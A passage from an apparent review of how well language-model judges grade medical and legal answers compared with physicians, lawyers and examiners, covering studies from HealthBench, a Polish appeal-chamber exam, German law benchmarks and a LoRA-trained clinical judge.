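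Safety may be hard to grade in pairs because the two answers are often about equally safe. When the researchers later used the judge to compare models, it produced more ties on safety than on any other criterion.

### How far physicians agree with each other

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest analysis of physicians' disagreement about AI answers. It uses 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion, nearly all of which were judged by two physicians each.

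Differences in personal strictness were a minor cause of disagreement among physicians. Which physician gave the verdict explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the individual case or due to chance. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Individual differences have more effect on a small panel, such as Afrasyab's, where there was an 18-point gap between the two clinicians.

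Missing information, however, did make disagreement more likely. Other physicians had already sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Type of question | Disagreement between physicians |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Physicians seem to agree fairly well on how a model should handle a question that medicine can't settle. They disagree more about what it should do when the user has left out information, which is the situation Afrasyab tested in both studies. A hospital could therefore get more consistent grades from experts by giving them fuller cases, but the improvement would probably be modest because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

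Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this because no physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies a second time and repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

Expert grades can also be unreliable when a grader does not do the work properly. In the first of Afrasyab's studies, one physician called 5.8% of the answers unsafe in one review set and 87.8% in another. In the second set, the physician gave nearly identical explanations for 79 of 90 answers. The other two physicians marked 17 and 19 answers as cut off or otherwise impossible to judge, while this one marked none. Afrasyab excluded this physician's grades from that set but kept those from the others.

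Excluding the one physician hardly changed the majority verdicts, because the other two agreed on 97% of the answers they could judge and would have outvoted the third. But if the excluded physician had been the only grader, most of GPT-5.4-nano's many flags would have looked correct. To notice a problem like this, a hospital needs at least two people to grade some of the same answers independently.

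Pakull and colleagues found that the judges' scores differed from the experts' even on cases where the experts agreed. By their measure, the difference was largest when the experts were unanimous, but the measure exaggerates this pattern because it penalises the same error more heavily when all experts agree. The judges' average distance from the experts' median score was slightly smaller on those cases.

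### A small judge that matched physicians on written criteria

The strongest result for a small judge without a reference answer comes from the same HealthBench verdicts. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B decide whether each answer met the physician-written criterion, and scored it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's official grader, scored 0.709. About 77% of the labels were "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

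On this task, a model that runs on one GPU therefore agreed with a physician about as well as a second physician would. This agreement doesn't show that the model was right more often than a physician. When physicians disagree, no grader can match all of them, and the score doesn't show whose verdict was better for the patient.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medical practice and compared nine judge setups with physicians' final verdicts on 997 items. Another small judge, Qwen3.8 27B, scored highest at 0.851, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.850. Letting Qwen reason before its verdict lowered its score to between 0.82 and 0.83.

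The physicians scored only 0.756, but this comparison favours the judge because the researchers compared each physician with another individual physician, and the judge with verdicts that a further review had corrected. If two physicians each make independent mistakes on 10% of the items, they will disagree on 18%, whereas a judge with the same error rate will disagree with a perfect standard on only 10%.

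Gemma's result also covers only part of HealthBench. The physicians graded 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, while most of the benchmark's criteria are specific to one conversation. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two small judges grade the same answers from gpt-oss 120B, and compared the scores with those OpenAI published for its own run of that model.

| Judge | Score on the full benchmark | Score on the general criteria |
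|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reported by OpenAI | 53.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3% | 90.1% |

Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria but more lenient on the specific ones, so its good agreement with physicians on the general criteria may not extend to the specific ones, which include the details most likely to matter to a particular patient. On the full benchmark, Qwen3 30B scored the same answers more than nine points higher than Gemma did, so a hospital can't switch between small judges and keep the same pass mark.

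### Listed criteria and unlisted dangers

Physicians do much of the difficult work when they write a criterion, because they decide which fact matters and what the answer must say about it. A judge that agrees with physicians on whether an answer meets the criterion may therefore still be poor at finding dangers that no criterion covers.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a commercial model of undisclosed size, screen medical training questions and answers for errors that nobody had listed. The two judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Ten errors are too few for a reliable rate, and the texts were different from HealthBench's. Still, the result is a reason not to use Gemma as an open-ended safety check based on its HealthBench score alone.

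Written criteria can also draw the line between safe and unsafe in the wrong place. Hisada and colleagues corrected many faults in the original HealthBench criteria, including one that deducted eight points for recommending appropriate first aid. Other criteria were sound but did not suit Japan. In one case, a user with chest pain needed to be told to call an ambulance. The translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers from 18 models met it. After the researchers replaced those numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 answers met the criterion, so a judge that applied the translated version correctly would have marked down 48 answers that gave correct emergency advice.

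## A Polish legal examination graded by a committee and by a model

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the 2025 entrance examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Human candidates must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in the field. An official committee failed all three models' exam papers, but an automated judge gave them high marks, even though it had official criteria and a reference answer. Criteria written by physicians and reference answers written by analysts had helped other automated judges agree with people.

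### One case and two sets of marks

In the written part of the examination, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set case. In the 2025 case, a public buyer had rejected a company's bid because a supporting document was incomplete, and the company appealed. Candidates had to decide whether the buyer should have asked for the missing material, and also address deadlines, fees and costs.

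Three models took the examination. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are commercial models of undisclosed size, and Bielik 2.6 is a Polish open-weight model with 11 billion parameters. They had the same time limits as the human candidates but, unlike them, could search statutes and earlier rulings. The researchers submitted the models' answers unedited.

The official committee and GPT-4o, a commercial model of undisclosed size, each graded the papers. GPT-4o's prompt contained the official criteria, the maximum points for each, and a 12-point answer key with the correct legal analysis. The table shows the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

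| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1's paper | Claude's paper | Bielik's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic and wording of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
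| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

A candidate needs at least 50 points to pass, so all three papers failed with the committee's marks but would have passed easily with GPT-4o's. Marks for legal provisions and facts accounted for 50 of the 51 points separating the two graders' totals for GPT-4.1's paper, and 47 of the 60 points for Claude's. The graders differed by only one point on language and style for these papers. The comparison in the fourth row is less certain because the study's tables describe that criterion as the flow of logic, while GPT-4o's prompt defined it as the precision and enforceability of the ruling.

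GPT-4o also gave the three papers similar totals, with the best and worst five points apart, compared with 29 points for the committee. Both ranked Bielik's paper last, but GPT-4o reversed the committee's order for the other two.

### Errors that fail a judgment

Bielik's paper relied on the wrong paragraph of Article 107 of the Public Procurement Law, which decides the case. In the English translation on the Polish government's website, gov.pl, paragraph 2 requires a buyer to ask a bidder to complete its supporting documents if the tender documents provide for this. Paragraph 3 removes that duty in some cases, such as when the buyer needs the document to score the bid. Bielik's paper applied paragraph 3, but the answer key applied paragraph 2 because the incomplete document had nothing to do with scoring.

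The choice between paragraphs 2 and 3 can decide who wins the contract. Under paragraph 2, a company with missing documents gets a chance to supply them and may still win, while under paragraph 3 the buyer has no duty to ask for them. GPT-4o found the mistake but called it a "minor discrepancy" and gave the exam paper 28 of 30 points for its use of legal provisions.

Claude's paper cited provisions that do not exist. Karp and colleagues give Article 514(4) of the same law as an example of a provision the models invented. A ruling that rests on an invented provision has no legal basis, and the losing side can discover this by looking up the article. GPT-4o commented that the paper had "correctly referenced" its provisions but could have explained some of them more fully.

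All three papers also got the costs wrong. According to the answer key, the buyer had to pay 18,760 zloty: 15,000 for the proceedings, 3,600 for the company's lawyer and 160 for travel. A mistake in the costs order can make the winner pay or make the order unenforceable. GPT-4o did not mention costs in its comments on the three papers and gave each of them 9 or 10 of the 10 points for a precise and enforceable ruling.

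Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it was supposed to decide, an error that can be detected without legal knowledge. The judgment also lacked a complete header and did not identify the parties properly. The committee gave it 1 point out of 20 for structure. GPT-4o gave it 15 and criticised the section numbering and titles.

### Why the answer key was not enough

Missing legal knowledge can't explain all of these mistakes, because the answer key stated which paragraph of Article 107 applied and who had to pay the costs. But it is a likely reason GPT-4o missed invented provisions. The key listed the correct conclusions but not the text of the law, so GPT-4o had to rely on its training to detect that Article 514(4) does not exist. A law firm could catch such errors without a better judge by using an ordinary program to look up every cited provision in the statute.

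GPT-4o may also have lacked some facts of the case, because the published prompt has a place for the exam paper but no separate place for the case file. The committee found that GPT-4.1's paper included an invented legal problem that was not in the case. GPT-4o could not easily have detected this if its only information about the case came from the answer key and the paper's own summary. Judges of clinical agents had the same difficulty when they could not see the patient's record.

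Legal-sounding prose is another possible explanation. The committee said that GPT-4.1's paper looked like a genuine ruling until read carefully, and that even committee members had at first found the papers convincing. An automated judge that rewards the usual layout and vocabulary of a judgment would give such a paper a high mark. Karp and colleagues favour this explanation and describe GPT-4o's feedback as superficial.

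Bielik's paper is evidence that style doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's marks. The committee gave the paper no points for legal terminology and found it so brief that it was hard to understand. GPT-4o gave it 4 of 5 points for legal language and judged parts of it too long. If style had determined the marks, this paper should have scored far below the other two. GPT-4o seems instead to have given similarly high marks to anything that broadly resembled a judgment.

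The comments suggest another cause, which is that GPT-4o sometimes found a serious fault but deducted very little for it, as with Bielik's use of Article 107. GPT-4o also criticized GPT-4.1's paper for not explaining how legal principles applied to the case, which is close to the committee's own criticism. Applying the law to the facts is the main purpose of a judgment. The committee gave the paper 0 of 30 points for its use of provisions, while GPT-4o deducted only two points.

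The prompt gave GPT-4o little guidance on how to weigh faults. Under the examination rules, a single cardinal error, meaning a fundamental legal or formal mistake, fails a paper regardless of its total score. The prompt omitted this rule and the number of points each item in the answer key was worth. It also required the points for each criterion before the list of faults, so GPT-4o produced the mark before describing what was wrong.

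A better prompt could ask for a separate verdict on each of the 12 items, and a program could then calculate the mark. A similar change helped judges find missing facts in clinical notes, but Karp and colleagues did not test this one. Errors outside the answer key, such as invented provisions, would still need another check.

### A Thai test of how much an omission should cost

Newer model judges can also detect that an answer omits a legal provision and still give it a fairly good mark. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar examination. Every grader received the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

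Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without naming the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The researchers studied three large commercial judges most closely: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. These judges named the missing provision every time and gave marks between 5.5 and 7.

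The graders therefore disagreed about how serious the omission was, even when they had all found it. The official rules allow 0 or 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify which description fits an answer that omits the decisive provision.

None of the 26 models consistently marked these answers as low as the strict examiner did, and 22 were in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. The 26 included small judges such as Gemma 4 31B, and the lenient group contained models of every size class tested. Most of the examiners were also lenient, so the models weren't necessarily wrong. But a law firm with stricter standards can't expect a judge to apply them by default, even if it chooses the judge that agrees best with the average expert. The firm would have to state in the rubric that an answer without the decisive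 provision fails, and then test whether the judge follows that rule.

The Thai results also show that a judge with a reference answer doesn't always inflate marks. On the other 12 answers, every model's average mark was between 5.5 and 6.3 out of 10, the same range as the examiners' averages. Averages can hide errors on individual answers, but the Polish marks were far too high even on average.

### How far the Polish result reaches

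The Polish study is best read as an early warning. It covers three exam papers and one judge, a general model released in 2024 that was not small. Bielik, which is small enough to run on one GPU, was a candidate rather than a judge, so the results don't show how a small judge would have marked the papers. They also don't support a claim as broad as the study's title, and later automated judges of legal answers have done better. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge agreed with human evaluators on 88% of answers to questions about Korean statutes, although it often passed generic answers that lacked necessary details.

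All three Polish papers also failed. Karp and colleagues did not have GPT-4o grade papers by human candidates who had passed, so it is unknown whether it would have given a sound judgment a clearly higher mark. It gave the failed papers 85 to 90 points, which left little room for a difference.

The committee's marks have a weakness too. Its members knew that language models had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. Confidentiality rules prevented the researchers from mixing these papers with those of human candidates. The members denied being stricter, saying the papers were so much worse than human ones. Bias could account for some lost points, but the papers also contained clear errors, such as an invented provision and a judgment dated before the appeal.

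### A similar ranking with different marks

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025), a study from Bangladesh also published in November 2025, reports more favourable results for automated judges as a way to rank systems. Its questions came from a Facebook group where lawyers answer members of the public. Four models answered 50 of the harder questions in Bengali. Practising lawyers and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, then graded the answers for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and clarity.

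| Model that answered | Average mark from lawyers (of 5) | Average mark from Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.25 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.96 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.38 | 3.18 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two models. The lawyers preferred GPT-4.1 Mini, and a question-by-question test of the marks showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's marks showed no clear difference between the two, though it slightly preferred the other model, which is from its own family. This could be a sign of bias, but one case is weak evidence. In the Polish examination, GPT-4o ranked a Claude model's paper above one by a model from GPT-4o's own maker.

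The judge's marks were less reliable than its ranking. The lawyers gave GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 4.33 for completeness, while the judge gave it 2.94. The judge gave the other three models higher marks for clarity than the lawyers did, with Llama getting 4.37 from the judge and 3.66 from the lawyers. If a legal aid office accepted only systems with an overall average of at least 3.5, DeepSeek R1 would pass on the lawyers' marks and fail on the judge's.

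Aftahee and colleagues compared average marks and did not report how often the judge and the lawyers agreed on individual answers. The similar ranking therefore doesn't show whether an office could rely on the judge to decide whether an answer is safe to send to a client.

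## A German law benchmark in which a mini model graded about as well as human reviewers

GPT-4o gave high marks to three Polish exam papers that an official committee failed. *BenGER* tested a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on a similar task in German law and got much better results. The judge had an expert's reference solution for every case. GPT-5.4-mini is a commercial "mini" model of undisclosed size, so its results are only indirect evidence about small judges.

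### Four steps and ten marks

German law students learn to work through each legal question in a case in four steps. Suppose a worker receives a written dismissal on 2 March and challenges it in court on 20 March. Part of the solution might look like this:

1. Hypothesis: her claim could fail because she sued too late.
2. Definition: a worker must challenge a written dismissal within three weeks of receiving it.
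3. Application: she received the notice on 2 March and sued 18 days later.
4. Result: she sued in time.

An answer can quote the rule and state a result without taking the third step, applying the rule to the facts, and fluent writing can make that omission hard to notice. The rubric therefore gives marks for the steps and very few for style.

| Part of the rubric | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct results | 20 |
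| Knowledge of definitions, provisions and disputed questions | 15 |
| Application of the law to the facts | 15 |
| Finding all the important issues | 10 |
| Choosing the right legal basis and order | 10 |
| Depth on the difficult issues | 10 |
| Use of the four steps | 10 |
| Organisation | 5 |
| Language and legal terms | 3 |
| Citations and care with the facts | 2 |

A solution passes with 50 points. The prompt describes good, middling and poor work for each part. It also includes instructions to give credit for defensible alternatives to the reference solution, give none for legal buzzwords without an argument, and deduct points only once for the same mistake.

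When GPT-5.4-mini answered 581 published exam cases itself, it passed only 46% of them by its own grading. Its performance as a judge therefore fits the pattern from the finance experiment, in which weaker models graded well once they had an expert's answer.

### How close the judge came to the reviewers

The human check covered 45 solutions to 15 new cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person who could use AI, and one from a model alone. Three reviewers graded each solution with the same rubric, without knowing who or what had written it. The case's author also graded each solution.

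Five people shared the blind reviews. *BenGER* places the group at about the level of law students around the first state examination, which comes at the end of university study. The mini model was therefore compared with advanced students more than with practising lawyers.

| Judge compared with the mean of three reviewers | 30 human-written solutions | 15 model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
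| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average distance, in points out of 100 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Judge's average mark minus the reviewers' | −0.01 | −0.47 |

The paper's abstract gives only the correlation and kappa from the left-hand column, where "human-written" includes solutions written with AI help. The judge's average mark was almost exactly right, but its individual marks were typically off by more than ten points.

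The reviewers also disagreed widely with each other. The highest and lowest of their three marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average, so two reviewers typically differed by about 16. If marks follow a bell curve, a fourth reviewer's mark would be about 13 points from the mean of the other three on average. The judge was slightly closer on human-written solutions, at 10.8 points.

Its weaker agreement on model-written solutions doesn't seem to come from those solutions being harder to grade, because the reviewers agreed with each other about as well on them as on solutions people had written without AI. The reliability of a single reviewer, where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for model-written solutions and 0.71 for those written without AI. It was lowest, at 0.46, for solutions people had written with AI help.

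GPT-5.4-mini was a good enough judge for comparing groups. It estimated that AI help raised people's marks by 15.7 points, compared with 13.6 from the blind reviewers' marks on a smaller sample. Five other judges ranked the 12 tested systems in nearly the same order as GPT-5.4-mini, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. But the six judges disagreed on how good a solution had to be to pass, and their pass rates on the same solutions ranged from 58% to 88%.

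### How far German examiners differ

This kind of disagreement is well known in German legal education. In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different grade"), Hufeld (2024) had 23 people grade 15 beginners' exams, with each exam receiving 15 or 16 independent grades. German law grades run from 0 to 18, and 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades could be expected to fall within one point of the exam's average.

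*BenGER* treats its reviewers' disagreement as comparable to that of Hufeld's graders, since its three reviewers' grades spanned 5.2 points on the same scale. This understates the reviewers' disagreement, because the gap between the highest and lowest grade grows with the number of graders, and Hufeld had five times as many per exam. If grades follow a bell curve, the standard deviation was about 3.1 points among the *BenGER* reviewers and about 1.8 among Hufeld's graders. *BenGER*'s cases were different and harder, which may explain some of the extra disagreement. Even so, "as good as another reviewer" was a fairly low standard here, and a judge that met it might not match a more consistent group of examiners.

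A detailed marking scheme can make graders more consistent, but it is not enough on its own. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, a later study co-written with Hufeld, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025) conclude that grading with a points scheme is more objective. The *BenGER* reviewers had such a scheme and still disagreed widely.

### Can the judge replace a reviewer?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that is stricter than correlation: it asks whether a judge could take the place of one human grader. As applied to the German solutions, it works like this:

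1. Set aside one reviewer, and keep the other reviewers' marks as the standard.
2. For each solution this reviewer graded, check whether the judge or the reviewer came closer to the others' marks.
3. Count a win for the judge if it did better than the reviewer, or at most slightly worse, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. "Slightly worse" means up to 15 percentage points here, an allowance for the fact that a judge is cheaper than a person.
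4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The winning rate is the share of reviewers the judge beat, and it passes with 0.5 or more.

One of the five reviewers had graded 21 of the human-written solutions. GPT-5.4-mini was closer to the other reviewers' grades on 62% of them and the reviewer was closer on 38%, which counted as a win for the model. Against another reviewer, the model was closer on 48% and the reviewer on 52%. That gap is within the allowance, but 21 solutions were too few to rule out a larger gap, so the comparison didn't count as a win. The model won against three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60.

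| Judge | Winning rate, human-written | Winning rate, model-written | Average mark minus the reviewers', model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.00 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.00 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +16.7 |

On human-written solutions, the mini model did as well as Opus 4.7, a flagship that is presumably much larger. The other four judges failed, including Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters and beat none of the human reviewers. Qwen3.5 was the most generous judge on these solutions, by almost nine points on average, which probably explains much of its failure.

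These winning rates are very uncertain. With five reviewers, one win or loss moves the rate by 0.20, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Each reviewer had graded 7 to 21 solutions of either kind, while the test's creators recommend 50 to 100. *BenGER* calls the pass "a promising direction, not an established result" and states that nobody has validated the judge for marking students' exams or for legal practice.

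The test was also designed for studies in which the same people grade every item, but here only three of the five reviewers graded each solution. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version without this requirement. This version repeatedly replaces one human mark with the judge's and checks whether the graders still agree about as well as before. About 100 items are often enough, which is more than twice as many as the German check used. In trials on real data, language models passed in about half of the setups, and the task affected the result most.

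### Why the judge failed on model-written solutions

A law firm would use a judge mostly on drafts written by models, and GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate on model-written solutions was 0.00. In another version of the test, the case author's grade was the standard, and the judge won against a reviewer if it came about as close to that grade as the reviewer did. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rates were the same, at 0.60 on human-written solutions and 0.00 on model-written ones.

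This failure is partly due to small numbers. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written solutions, which made a win hard to achieve. On six of nine solutions, the judge's grades were closer than one reviewer's to those of the other reviewers, but that wasn't enough for a win.

But the judge's marks did get worse on model-written solutions. When it was compared with each of the five reviewers in turn, it was at least as close to the others as that reviewer was on an average of 62% of human-written solutions and 41% of model-written ones. Against one reviewer, it was as close on only one of 11 solutions. Five of the six judges had lower winning rates on model-written solutions, and the sixth, Qwen3.5, was already at zero. The good results on human-written solutions therefore can't be assumed to hold for model-written ones, although a winning rate of 0.00 doesn't mean that the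 judge was useless on them.

The judge agreed less with the reviewers on parts of the rubric that matter to a client. Its correlation with them dropped from 0.76 to 0.62 on the correctness of results, and by at least a similar amount on finding the issues, knowing the law and treating difficult points in depth. Disagreements were also concentrated in solutions that reached an outcome by a different route from the reference solution. A model may write such solutions more often than a student who has learned the standard approach, though the study did not test this.

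A preference for the reference solution's wording is a less likely cause, because the judge gave lower marks than the reviewers to solutions that shared more words and phrases with the reference. This could just mean that the judge used a narrower range of marks, since the solutions with the most overlap were usually the best.

### A small judge of Chinese sentencing factors

The German results don't show how well a judge that fits on one GPU would do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one, Qwen3-32B, in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*. They trained a model to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases and used Qwen3-32B to score an intermediate step, in which the model lists the facts that affect the sentence. In a fraud case, these might be the amount taken, a confession and the victim's forgiveness.

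To check the LLM judge, three legal experts rated the lists for 200 cases on a scale of 1 to 10. Three LLM judges rated the same lists with the same instructions.

| Grader | Correlation with the experts' combined rating |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o | 0.324 |
| Experts with each other | 0.637 |

The small judge agreed with the experts almost as much as they agreed with each other, and much more than two larger models did. The comparison with the experts slightly favors the small judge, because it was measured against their combined rating, which is easier to agree with than a single expert's.

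Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have seen less Chinese legal text in training. If so, exposure to the local law can matter more than size, and a well-known commercial model may not be the best judge of a firm's work outside the English-speaking world. But this explanation is a guess, and it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3, a very large Chinese model, did clearly worse than Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B may have had an advantage because the lists came from Qwen3-8B, a model in the same family. The judges also mainly had to check whether the facts of the case supported each factor, which is partly a test of careful reading.

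Results for models that answer legal questions give the idea some further support. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a person asking for legal advice has left out a decisive fact. LegalOne, a Chinese legal model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, ahead of five general open-weight models (0.60 to 0.65). Three leading commercial models did better, at 0.70 to 0.72, and another Chinese legal model, with 7 billion parameters, came last at 0.42. Legal training can therefore make up for some lack of size, but a legal model can still do poorly.

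Further training on legal text can also make a model overconfident. *Beyond Case Law*, the study of Korean statutes, gave two Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters further training on Korean legal text. The models then answered more questions correctly when they had all the necessary provisions, but when a provision was missing, they were less likely than before to respond that they could not determine the answer. They were answering multiple-choice questions, not judging, but a judge with the same overconfidence might approve a draft without having the provision needed to check it.

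### A judge of statute questions that was too strict

The judge in the Korean study was GPT-4o, which had graded far too generously in the Polish examination but was too strict here. It graded answers to real questions about fire-safety rules, such as whether corridors and stairs count towards the capacity of a sports facility. The prompt included the official answer from the National Fire Agency, and GPT-4o had to mark each answer correct or incorrect. Two of the researchers, who were not lawyers, also graded the answers, using the official answer and the relevant provisions.

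| | Researchers: correct | Researchers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the researchers on 88% of answers overall, but it rejected 15% of the answers they considered right and accepted only about 3% of those they considered wrong. The paper says the judge frequently accepted generic answers, but by the paper's own count such mistakes were rare.

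The judge was strict largely because the official answers were often brief. It treated them as complete and marked down answers that contained more detail. GPT-4o had written the answers it was judging, so any preference for its own work was too weak to make it lenient.

A safety check that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient, although false alarms create extra work. If only 1% of answers were wrong and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 6% of its rejections would be justified. A reference answer that lists acceptable additions might reduce false alarms, but the study did not test this.

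### Errors that would harm a client

None of these tests measures how often a judge catches a rare error that would harm a client. The Korean study comes closest because it counts the wrong answers that the judge passed. But it doesn't separate harmless errors from ones that would leave a building without sprinklers, and its judge had an official answer to every question. The Chinese study reports only correlations, which can be high even if the judge overlooks the one factor that would have shortened a defendant's sentence.

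The German benchmark's rubric itself makes such errors hard to see. Suppose a solution to the dismissal case is excellent except that it gives the worker three months to sue. One wrong essential result limits a solution to between 10 and 14 of the 20 points for results, and a wrong definition might reduce the mark for legal knowledge to between 8 and 11 of 15. The judge shouldn't deduct more for conclusions that follow from the mistake. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would therefore give the solution 83 to 90 points, a very good mark of at least 13 on the German scale of 18, even though a client who relied on it could lose her case.

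That is reasonable for an exam, which measures what a student has learned. A firm checking advice needs to flag mistakes such as a wrong deadline separately, much as one fundamental error fails a paper under the Polish rule.

*BenGER* counts one serious type of error, solutions that are well constructed but rely on the wrong provisions. It found 541 among 6,959 model-written solutions to published cases, including 11% of the solutions from open-weight models and 3% of those from flagships. These counts come from the judge's own scores, so they include only the errors it detected. To find out how many it missed, researchers could plant wrong deadlines and inapplicable provisions in sound legal drafts, as Ghafouri did with clinical errors.

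## Training a small judge on physicians' scores

In most of the experiments so far, experts wrote something for the judge to read, such as a reference answer or a rubric. Experts can also grade some answers themselves, and a small model can then learn from their scores to grade as they do. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, used this method to build PrecepTron, a judge based on Qwen3-32B. PrecepTron is at the upper size limit for a small judge and runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

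### The physicians' scores

The training scores come from GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset that Buckley and colleagues assembled mainly from seven published studies. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The experiments with judges used five tasks:

- Published cases: a list of possible diagnoses for a difficult case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, scored from 0 to 5 by whether it includes the right one.
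- Landmark cases: a diagnostic analysis scored on a 19-point rubric, with points for evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis and the next steps.
- Management cases: questions about tests and treatment, each with its own rubric.
- Consultation notes: notes scored out of 10 for how well they summarise a case and explain the diagnosis.
- Emergency cases: lists of diagnoses for real patients at a Boston hospital, scored in the same way as the published cases.

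A judge "agreed" with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on the 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% on the other scales.

Large commercial models disagreed with the physicians and with each other when given only the published rubrics. On the landmark cases, the physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro both awarded an average of 74% of the available points, while GPT-5 awarded 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 awarded 57%. Claude was the harshest of the three models on the landmark cases but the most generous on the emergency cases, so adding a fixed number of points to its scores would not have corrected them.

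The five small open models, of 8 to 32 billion parameters, generally agreed less with the physicians. But Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B agreed with them on 87% of answers to the published cases, the same as GPT-5. Mistral 3 8B agreed on only 53%.

### How low-rank adaptation works

A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary retraining can change every number, which takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

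W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. If B has 5,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,000 columns, together they contain only 160,000 numbers. Their product is the same size as W₀, so it can adjust every number in W₀, but only through combinations of 16 patterns. The number of patterns is the rank of the correction, and Buckley and colleagues also used a rank of 16.

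The training program gives PrecepTron an answer with its rubric and adjusts A and B to make the physicians' score a more likely output. One GPU was enough for this. Training produces a small add-on for each rubric, and a hospital can switch between add-ons without storing another copy of the whole model. Buckley and colleagues suspect that such brief, limited training also keeps the model from memorising its few examples or losing what it learned in earlier training.

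### Balancing the scores

Physicians give high scores to most answers from a good model. If 80 of 100 training answers have high scores, a judge can do well in training by giving almost everything a high score. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues divided the training answers into those with low, middle and high scores. They repeated the answers in the smaller groups until each group was as large as the largest or five times its original size, whichever came first. With 80 high, 15 middle and 5 low scores, the judge would train on 80, 75 and 25 answers.

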